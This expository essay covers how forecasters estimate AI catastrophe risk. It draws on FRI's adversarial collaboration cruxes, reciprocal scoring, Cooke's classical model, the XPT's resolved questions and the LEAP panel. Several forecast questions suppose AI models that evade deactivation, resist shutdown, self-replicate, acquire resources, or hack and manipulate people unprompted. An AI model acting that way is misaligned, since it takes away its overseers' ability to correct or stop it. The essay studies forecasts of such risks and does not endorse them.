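With logarithms to base 10, the example gives 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013. The best possible question, which would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, would be worth 0.244 to someone whose estimate is 25%. The crux in the example provides only about 5% of that maximum, because the answer that would cut the person's estimate by three-quarters has a 20% chance, and the more likely answer would change the estimate only slightly.

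At least half of the concerned participants had a question worth at least 5.3% of their maximum, and at least half of the skeptics had one worth at least 9.5%. These figures somewhat overstate the questions' value, because each participant's best question was picked from more than 30, and some will have ranked first because the person happened to give an extreme answer in a ten-minute forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for the question with the highest median value across each group. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the best provided 2.4% of the maximum for the concerned group and 1.2% for the skeptics. In both cases, the question was about whether people the group already trusted would change their minds.

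### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them together. FRI therefore used a second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), which compares two people's present disagreement with the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer. If their forecasts are a and b:

disagreement = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

VOD = disagreement now − expected disagreement after the answer

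A positive VOD means the two people should end up closer together. They may disagree about how likely the crux is, so FRI combined their estimates using the geometric mean of their odds.

The best convergent crux asked whether an independent evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The question named ARC Evals, an organization now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, but similar evaluators would count too. FRI calculated the VOD for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The pair in the middle, by the share of disagreement removed, had the aliases Blake and Yael:

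| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an evaluator finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if an evaluator finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if no evaluator finds them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The combined probability of a positive finding is 22.17%. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer should remove 5.35% of the pair's disagreement, which they expressed as a fall from 22.7 points to 21.48. That conversion applies a percentage calculated from KL divergences to a gap measured in percentage points. Averaging the two gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7. By either calculation, resolving the best crux that 22 people and a research team found in eight weeks would narrow a 23-point gap by about one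 point on average.

The gap is expected to narrow only because Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the finding is. By Yael's own numbers, Yael's future forecast averages 22.9%, the same as today's, and Blake's average does not change either. Combining their probabilities for the finding replaces Yael's 31.5% with about 22%, which gives more weight to the outcome that would reassure Yael. If both had given the finding the same probability, the expected gap in percentage points would not have shrunk, provided Yael remained more worried than Blake whatever happened.

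A crux can bring two people much closer only if they disagree about whether something will happen but agree about what it would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example in which Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%. Alice sees a 1% chance that AI will transform the economy by 2030, and Bob sees a 44% chance. If it happened, both would raise their estimate of the risk to 90%, and if it didn't, both would go below 1%. Resolving this question would remove 99.3% of their disagreement, so the measure can detect a strong crux. By contrast, Blake's forecast hardly depends on what the evaluators find, and a positive finding would leave the pair further apart.

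Other skeptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median skeptic's forecast would rise tenfold after a positive finding, from 0.10% to 1%, but the median skeptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance. A low forecast also limits how much a skeptic can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later being at 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

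Skeptics may learn more from these evaluations than they expect. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the question's value to the skeptics using the concerned group's estimates of how likely a positive finding is. The median value rose about 120-fold, and the question moved from eighth to second among the skeptics' cruxes. So if the concerned participants are right about what AI will soon be able to do, evaluation results could change skeptics' minds considerably, though probably not enough to bring them near 20%.

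The concerned participants disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some would be more worried because dangerous AI would have arrived sooner than they expected. Others would be less worried because the finding would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time for governments to respond. The group's median forecast was 25% with a positive finding and 22.8% without one.

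### Events that would move one side

Most of the other questions mattered to one group and hardly at all to the other. The table gives the median answers for some of the events that would change at least one group's forecast, from starting points of 25% and 0.10%:

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (skeptics) | Risk if it happens (concerned) | Risk if it happens (skeptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
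| Two major powers at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| Enforced six-month international pause in AI research | 5% | 3% | 9% | 0.09% |
| AI found to have swayed an election on its own initiative | 2% | 0.3% | 20% | 1% |
| Two AI disasters, the second larger than the first | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |

The concerned participants cared most about whether researchers would solve alignment. A theoretical solution would nearly end their worry, but it would not change the median skeptic's view at all. The skeptics cared about demonstrations of harm. Many of them doubted theoretical arguments in general and considered alignment a theoretical problem, so a theoretical solution gave them no reason to revise their views.

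Six questions had no value for the median member of either group, including some that are prominent in public debate. One was whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030, and another was whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release. FRI's wording may explain some of these results. For example, both groups considered instrumental convergence important, but the question about it required only four peer-reviewed demonstrations, which one concerned participant thought would be easy to produce.

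Participants disagreed about what much faster economic growth would show. The concerned group's median chance of world output growing by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 was 43%, compared with 2% for the skeptics. If it happened, ten of the 22 participants would be more worried about catastrophe, eight would be less worried, and four would not change their forecast. Some saw such growth as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it. Economists and AI researchers often argue about whether explosive growth is coming, but settling that question would have increased the disagreement between the typical pair in this group.

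These conditional forecasts are fragile. FRI asked about the two AI disasters twice, first as a ten-minute question and then as a one-hour question with nearly the same wording. The concerned group's median risk after the disasters was 37% in the quick version and 17% in the slower one, so the disasters went from raising the group's forecast sharply to lowering it slightly. Individual answers to the slower version ranged from 6% to 90%. Participants may also be poor judges of what would change their forecasts. The concerned group expected policy changes to make little difference, yet three of its members lowered their forecasts during the study because governments were paying attention.

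With 11 people in each group, chance also affected the rankings. Rosenberg and colleagues used bootstrapping to see how often each question would have kept its rank. A few top questions stayed near the top, but the order of many others was mostly noise.

### What will settle the cruxes

Most of the questions cannot resolve negatively until their deadlines, around 2030. They could resolve positively sooner, but several set stricter conditions than their short titles suggest. The best convergent crux resolves positively only if an evaluator concludes that leading models have all three abilities, in real conditions or a close simulation. An AI system would not meet this standard just by breaking into a company's network. If evaluators disagreed, a panel would try to determine what most of them believed.

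Even then, the two groups might disagree about how much the answer meant. One skeptic pointed out that the answer to whether models had the three abilities could be "Yes, but only barely", and that people would strengthen their safeguards in response. Rosenberg and colleagues credit the researcher Alex Lawsen with a related point. When asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried person may picture a system defying a powerful government, while an unworried person pictures a harmless incident that technically qualifies. They could then give different conditional forecasts even if they would respond to any particular event in the same way.

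A question about AI developers shutting down their own systems is much easier to satisfy. It only requires a developer to try to disable a system that cost at least $10 million after the system has, for example, hacked something or tried to manipulate people without being told to. The concerned group gave this a 30% chance and the skeptics 5%. A positive answer would leave their median forecasts at 30% and 0.20%, so an incident that satisfied the question and made news worldwide could still leave the gap between the groups about as wide as before.

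Another question was whether AI will be responsible for solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The skeptics gave this a 20% chance, and the other group gave it 10%. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers has to judge whether AI found the key parts of the solution, so a company's announcement would not be enough. A positive answer would barely change either group's view of the risk. Both groups could therefore be badly wrong about how fast AI advances and still learn little about which of them is right about catastrophe.

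### The next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. The list included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a world in which the median person rates their life below 4 out of 10, in each case because of AI. The groups gave these median probabilities that at least one of them would happen:

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
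|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Rosenberg and colleagues take the similar totals of 40% and 30% as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less over longer periods and about a broader set of harms. The effects of the longer period and the broader definition depend on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the final medians were 20% and 0.12%, a ratio of about 170. Including the other harms by 2100 lowers the ratio to 4.6, and extending the period to 1,000 years lowers it to 1.3, so the broader definition accounts for most of the reduction. In percentage points, though, the broader definition widens the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period narrows it, to 10.

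The groups also had different disasters in mind, at least for this century. The median estimate of the chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and about 0.02% among the skeptics. The skeptics put most of their 7.6% on people leading miserable lives, for instance under a global surveillance state. They were also less hopeful about the best outcomes, giving a 13.5% chance that powerful AI would arrive and the median person would rate their life above 8 out of 10, compared with the concerned group's 38%.

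Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 skeptics answering "never". The skeptics expected a long tail of important tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and reluctance or inability to use powerful systems. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

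The 405-year difference between the dates may partly reflect different interpretations of displacement. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people deferred to AI advisers that truly served their interests, or gradually turned themselves into artificial intelligences. Some skeptics expected people and AI to merge over time. A participant who did not count merging as displacement would give a later date than one who did, even if both expected the same future.

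Several skeptics objected that a low forecast did not mean they were unconcerned. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. The groups' policy preferences may therefore be closer than their probabilities, as the XPT participants' priorities were.

### Which outcome needs the long chain of events?

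Some of the disagreement had little to do with AI. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi noticed that skeptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities, while concerned participants did the same with the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. If each list has five steps and each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the skeptic gets about a 3% chance of extinction and the concerned participant gets about a 3% chance of survival.

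The multiplication can't show which list to start from. The skeptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so the burden of proof lay with anyone who predicted its end. The concerned group thought the extraordinary claim was that people would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent than themselves, and pointed out that many large mammals had died out after humans arrived.

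None of FRI's 37 questions addressed these starting points directly, since all were about future events. But starting points can also rest on historical claims that people can check now. One concerned participant had based part of their forecast on how often *Homo sapiens* drove other human species to extinction. During the study, they found evidence that the record was less bleak than they had thought, and lowered their forecast from 22.9% to 17.5%.

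## Scoring forecasters before the outcome is known

Most of the cruxes that FRI identified will stay open until about 2030, and few of the people who estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 will live to see the outcome. In the meantime, anyone who uses the forecasts has to decide whose to trust. Organizers can pay panelists for predicting one another's answers and check those predictions the same day. They can also score panelists on questions whose answers are already known or soon will be, and hope that those who do well are also better at forecasting catastrophe.

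### Paying people to predict each other

An intersubjective forecast is a prediction of what other panelists will answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to pay for such forecasts. The organizers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into two teams with no contact. Each person predicts the other team's median answer, and the prize shrinks as the squared difference between the prediction and that median grows. If the other team's five members put the probability of some disaster at 1%, 2%, 4%, 10% and 30%, their median is 4%. The squared error is then 1 for a prediction of 5% and 36 for a prediction of 10%.

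The hope is that trying to match careful people amounts to trying to be right. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, if all the teams expect the others to strive for accuracy, they will converge on the most accurate answer.

Forecasters could also converge on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win only if all three answers match. If all three answer 0, none of them gains by switching alone, and the same is true if all three answer 500 million.

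Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer remains stable if we also assume that at least one forecaster always does the serious work, the others know this, the prize is worth the effort, and everyone who does the work expects the others who do it to reach the same answer. A forecaster can then win only by doing the work too.

For AI catastrophe, the hardest assumption to defend is that careful people reach the same answer. After four months, the XPT's two groups still had estimates of extinction risk that differed about eightfold. When careful people disagree this much, a forecaster predicting another team's answer mainly needs to know who is on the team, which requires no knowledge of AI. The XPT's briefing had also listed four earlier estimates of 5%, an obvious number to choose for anyone trying to match strangers' answers.

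Karger and colleagues discuss four ways forecasters might depart from their honest best guess. A forecaster might expect the other team to be biased, might ignore evidence that the other team lacks, might be lazy, or might collude with a friend on the other side. The proposed remedies include recruiting people with strong records, having judges rate the explanations, and keeping team membership anonymous.

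Large teams reduce the risk that the other team may lack a piece of evidence. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the prize depends on the other team's median, so whoever finds the article also has to persuade enough teammates to change that median. The 0.5% figure also holds only if the 50 searches are independent, and people who read the same newsletters will tend to miss the same articles.

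### The pull toward public evidence

In Karger and colleagues' formal model, each forecaster works to obtain a private clue, which equals the truth plus an independent error. A forecaster with no other information should expect both the truth and the others' average to equal that clue, so reporting it is the best way both to be right and to win the prize.

This changes if everyone also sees a public clue, such as a well-known report. Let m be the weight that private evidence deserves in an honest estimate, and let w be the share of a forecaster's motivation that comes from matching the others, with the rest coming from wanting to be right. Adding a public clue to the model and solving it gives the weight that forecasters will actually put on their private evidence:

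weight on private evidence = (1 − w)m / (1 − wm)

If the two clues are equally reliable, m is 0.5, and a forecaster who cares only about the truth (w = 0) weights them equally. The weight on private evidence falls to about 0.17 if 80% of the forecaster's motivation comes from matching others, and to zero if all of it does. The public clue is more useful for predicting other people because they have all seen it. Karger and colleagues cite a related theoretical result by Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen, who showed that paying two people to give matching answers elicits what is common knowledge between them.

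The worry that reciprocal scoring rewards guessing what the crowd will say is partly right, even when nobody is lazy or dishonest. If the published forecasts also earned the prize, the method would encourage panelists to set aside whatever they alone knew, which would correlate their errors. This matters less when panelists have little private evidence, as may be the case for AI catastrophe.

### An experiment with known outcomes

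Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve at the end of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One group could win $100 bonuses for coming closest to the real outcomes. Another could win the same bonuses for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the third had a lottery with no reward for accuracy. The table shows the median participant's error in standard deviations from the third group's average, so lower numbers are better:

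| Group | Error of best guess | Error over full range of percentiles | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Paid to predict outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Paid to predict superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

People paid to predict the superforecasters did about as well on best guesses as people paid to predict reality, and both groups did better than the unrewarded group. On the measure that used their whole range of percentiles, the people predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than those predicting reality (p = 0.03). For questions like these, paying people to predict a good crowd instead of reality reduces accuracy only a little.

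The superforecasters in this experiment were competing for a prize for predicting the real outcomes, so participants who tried to match them were indirectly trying to predict those outcomes too. On extinction by 2100, nobody on either side has a reward tied to the truth, so each team would be predicting the other's predictions. The experiment can't show what happens in that case. It would be hard to design one that does, because the researchers would need to know an answer that none of the participants ever expected to learn.

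In another study, two teams of a dozen highly accurate forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how government policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams' forecasts converged, and Karger and colleagues say the resulting policy rankings stand up well in hindsight. The convergence alone is weak evidence of accuracy, since the teams were competing for prizes that rewarded it.

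### Asking for a belief and a prediction

If a tournament rewards forecasters for predicting the other team's answer and accepts only one number, someone who believes the risk is 10% but expects the other team to say 1% has to choose between honesty and the prize. In their 2022 proposal for existential-risk tournaments, Karger and colleagues recommended "shadowing", in which forecasters give both their own probability for an event decades away and their prediction of the other team's median.

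The XPT scored forecasters before the outcome was known on its questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. A participant could forecast 10% and predict that the others would say 1% without losing money, so the prize gave nobody a reason to misreport a belief. Such answers are also useful evidence about herding, because the participant knows what the others think and still disagrees.

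However, when the two numbers are separate, the prize depends only on the prediction about other people, so a participant loses no money by entering the first thing that comes to mind as their own forecast. The payment can improve that forecast only indirectly, if people think harder about AI in order to predict what others will conclude. People who did well at the predictions may also deserve more trust, but that is a hypothesis, and paying them doesn't make it true.

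### The best predictors were less worried

Rose Hadshar, writing with FRI, compared the AI forecasts of the top fifth of scorers in each group with those of the whole group. The figures are medians for 2100:

| Outcome | All superforecasters | Top-scoring superforecasters | All AI experts | Top-scoring AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

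The two groups' top scorers also gave much closer forecasts. Among them, the experts' median probability of extinction was 2.7 times the superforecasters', compared with 7.9 times overall. But there were only five top-scoring AI experts, so their median is one person's answer. The pattern across the whole tournament is stronger evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, not just AI.

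Superforecasters scored higher than experts at predicting other people's forecasts, but this does not establish that they are better judges of risk or that the risk is low. Hadshar cites some evidence that these reciprocal scores go with short-run accuracy, but says it is unclear whether this extends to long-run accuracy. The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so Hadshar suggests that they may simply know each other better.

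Projection could produce the same pattern, because people who aren't sure what others think often start from their own opinion. A superforecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 0.4% and assumes that colleagues agree will predict the superforecasters' median almost perfectly, without needing any insight into AI or other people. An expert who puts it at 20% and assumes that everyone agrees will be far off for both groups.

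The scoring scale may also have helped the less worried forecasters. If the score depends on errors in percentage points, as in the original rule, it penalizes guessing too low much less than guessing too high by the same factor. When the true median is 3%, a guess ten times too low misses by 2.7 points, and a guess ten times too high misses by 27. People with low estimates would then win more often even if everyone were equally bad at predicting others. Scoring in log-odds would remove most of this advantage.

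Karger and colleagues report that the strongest proponents of AI risk in the tournament overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. These participants' own forecasts were also particularly extreme, but only for the long run. Their predictions about other people could be checked against the forecasts those people gave, whereas their probabilities of extinction had no known correct answer. Projecting their own views onto others would explain the mistake, and so would spending time mostly with other worried people. Either would be a reason to doubt their sense of how widely others share their view, but would be a reason to doubt the view itself only to the extent that their forecasts relied on that supposed agreement.

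### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke set out the older approach, which risk analysts now call the classical model, in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Along with the questions of real interest, experts answer "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the organizers already know or will soon learn. Their performance on the seed questions determines how much weight their other answers get.

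For each quantity, an expert gives a median and two limits, one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below and another that it has a 5% chance of falling above. These three numbers mark out four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. With 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1. Here are two invented experts:

| | Below the lower limit | Lower limit to median | Median to upper limit | Above the upper limit |
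|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Frida | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Gus | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get counts at least this far from the expected counts. The distance is 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ), where N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in interval i, and pᵢ is the share that should have. Cooke compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Frida's distance is about 4.0, which gives a calibration score of 0.27. Gus's distance is about 20.4, which gives a score of 0.00014, because half of the true values fell outside limits that should have contained 90% of them.

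A well-calibrated expert can still be unhelpful, for instance by giving enormous ranges. The information score therefore measures how concentrated an expert's answers are, compared with spreading the probability evenly over a range wide enough to cover all the experts' answers. For one question, the score is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the fraction of that range that interval i takes up. The expert's final score is the average over the questions. If the range is 0 to 100 for every question, Frida, whose lower limit, median and upper limit are always 20, 50 and 80, scores 0.23, and Gus, whose values are always 40, 50 and 60, scores 1.15.

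An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Without a cutoff, Frida's weight is about 0.06 and Gus's is 0.00016. The combined forecast is a weighted average of their probability distributions, with the weights scaled to add up to one, so Frida's distribution gets 99.7% of the weight. Gus's information score was five times Frida's, but calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, so they usually determine the weights.

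Scoring experts on seed questions suits a panel of engineers estimating how fast a valve corrodes, because the seed questions can be about other valves. For AI catastrophe, the organizers could ask about benchmark scores or spending on computer chips, but they would have to assume that people who are well calibrated on those topics are also well calibrated about extinction. The method also scores each expert separately, so two well-calibrated experts who learned everything from the same sources both get high weights, even though the second adds little information to the first.

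### Thirty-eight XPT questions with answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved and could serve as seed questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the results. (The earlier count was 59 questions, and the larger number probably counts each date separately.) FRI did not use Cooke's weights, but it asked the same question of whether people who forecast the short run well hold different views about the long run.

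Four of the resolved questions were about how well AI systems would perform on benchmarks or in competition. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth was when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

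| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The experts had given each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the results would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how fast language models improved after 2022, so someone who misjudged that would be wrong on all four. If we count them as a single question, the results favor the experts by only about 3 to 1.

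The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The AI experts and the climate experts were mostly different people, but both groups expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did. This made the AI experts more accurate than the superforecasters and the climate experts less accurate.

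Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. So the participants' errors were independent enough for pooling to help a good deal, at least on questions of this kind.

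FRI then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their forecasts of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants with high reciprocal scores, however, tended to give low estimates of risk, so the two ways of scoring forecasters before the outcome is known produced different results.

A near-zero correlation would be more informative if the accuracy scores were more reliable. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post in the newsletter Telling the Future by a participant in the tournament that first identified superforecasters, estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Only 38 XPT questions had resolved, and participants had answered a random selection of the short-run ones. If 30% of the variation in scores reflected real skill, and the true correlation between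 skill and long-run forecasts were 0.3, the measured correlation would be about 0.16. With 110 participants, chance alone often produces a correlation of 0.1 in either direction, so FRI could easily have missed a relationship of this size.

### Why near-term skill need not transfer

The success of the no-change rule suggests that the 38 questions largely rewarded people for expecting little change. FRI explains that many of them were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Someone who habitually predicts continuity would do well on such questions and would also give a low probability of extinction. Their good record would not help much in judging the risk, because a catastrophe would be the kind of change they habitually fail to predict.

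Accurate predictions of AI's abilities also would not settle most of the disagreement about risk. The superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but someone could have predicted the Olympiad result and still thought that killing everyone would be too hard for AI. The two sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration disagreed largely about AI's goals, and benchmark scores reveal little about those.

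Waiting for the risk questions to resolve will not help for a long time either. The median expert gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 0.01%. If none happens by then, the experts will have assigned 99.65% to the actual outcome and the superforecasters 99.99%. The evidence will favor the superforecasters by only 1.003 to 1, even though the two estimates differed 35-fold. If a catastrophe does happen, the evidence will favor the experts by 35 to 1.

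The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. FRI plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk. That would be a better test than accuracy over two or three years, though the period is still far shorter than the time until 2100.

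### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), launched in June 2025, lets researchers follow the same people's forecasts as AI changes. *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project involving AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. In roughly monthly surveys, panelists give probabilities, or quantities and dates with a range of uncertainty, and explain their reasoning. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation. The panel's superforecasters earned that title mostly in geopolitical tournaments.

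LEAP is more like the first round of a Delphi study than like the XPT. In its account of the eighth survey, FRI mentions no discussion between panelists and no revision after seeing others' answers. But FRI publishes the results of each survey, including forecasts for questions it later repeats. Panelists can look up the earlier median before answering a repeated question, so later answers may be less independent than the first ones.

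Some LEAP questions are intersubjective. In one, panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. An answer of 20% for rapid progress might come from someone who is sure that a fifth of the panel will choose it, or from someone who sees a one-in-five chance that everybody will. Neither has given a probability that progress will be rapid. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* says FRI revised its report after an error over this framing, which the blogger titotal later explained in detail. If FRI had also asked for panelists' own probabilities of each scenario, readers would have been less likely to confuse those with the predicted shares of the panel.

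The eighth survey, from April and May 2026, used a similar method for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panelists estimated the chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition required a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80%. Assuming the panel did agree, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Letting a panel decide avoids a long legal definition, but LEAP is due to run for only three years, so a forecast for 2050 depends on the opinion of a panel that may no longer exist.

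Few of LEAP's forecasts have resolved, but early signs suggest that its experts, like the XPT's, underestimate how fast AI progresses. One question used a measure from METR, the evaluator that appeared in the best convergent crux. METR estimates the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI model can complete at least 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On May 8, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The survey closed on May 11, so a few panelists may have seen this result before answering.

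The median expert also expected the record to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Eight hours is fewer than one and a half doublings away from the Mythos result.

In the XPT, superforecasters expected AI to advance more slowly than the experts did. LEAP's superforecasters expect slightly faster progress than its experts do, both on METR's measure and on AGI. The superforecasters may have learned from being wrong, but the two studies also used different experts. The XPT's experts included many people with ties to effective altruism who study existential risk, while LEAP recruits more widely. The apparent gap between experts and skilled forecasters may depend a good deal on which experts the organizers invite.

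The forecasts of experts and superforecasters in LEAP have also converged somewhat without any debate. In its first and eighth surveys, panelists estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 panelists who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap from 0.36 to 0.17. In the XPT, by contrast, the gap on extinction narrowed while both medians fell. Nine months of AI news is a likely cause of the rise in LEAP, though panelists could also have seen the earlier results and moved toward them.

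The published results of the eighth survey don't include a probability of an AI catastrophe. The closest result concerns AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, which 57.5% of the experts, 69.8% of the superforecasters and 42% of the public expected to be positive. Silver's scale measures how much a technology changes the world, not whether the change is good, so someone who expects AI to drive humanity extinct by 2040 and someone who expects it to end disease and poverty could both choose level 10.

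## What lasting disagreement shows about independence and herding

The experts and superforecasters in the XPT could read one another's forecasts for months, but the experts' median for extinction from AI still ended up eight times the superforecasters'. A theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976 implies that ideally rational people could not disagree like this, because their estimates would have to be identical. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about groups in which any member can act alone, lists the theorem's assumptions. The people must be rational and start with identical priors, the probabilities they would give before seeing any evidence. Their current estimates and their rationality must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

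An invented example shows why. Lena and Marco both start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Lena finds evidence that is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, and goes up to 31%. Marco finds unrelated evidence that is half as likely if the danger is real, and drops to 5%. They then tell each other only these two numbers. Each knows where the other started, so Lena can tell that Marco's evidence halved his odds, and she halves hers. Marco multiplies his by four, and both arrive at 18%.

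Agreement of this kind can fall outside the range of the original estimates. If Marco's evidence had also been worth a factor of four, both would have said 31% at first and 64% after comparing numbers. Herding can't produce that result, because someone who moves toward other people's numbers never goes past all of them.

If Marco had started at 0.1%, he and Lena could agree that their combined evidence doubles the odds and still end up at 0.2% and 18%. They would be as far apart in log-odds as before they saw any evidence, because evidence that both interpret the same way adds the same amount to each person's log-odds.

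Real panels break all of these assumptions to some degree. *The Unilateralist's Curse* calls identical priors the most doubtful one, and adds that obstacles to sharing data can also be obstacles to sharing honest estimates. Rationality was a smaller problem in FRI's 2023 adversarial collaboration, at least by a basic test. Rosenberg and colleagues had to drop only 13 conditional forecasts, 2% of the total, for logical incoherence. But the theorem also requires each side to be sure that the other side reasons well, and the skeptics and the concerned participants largely did not trust each other's analyses. Their distrust was not personal dislike, since seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group.

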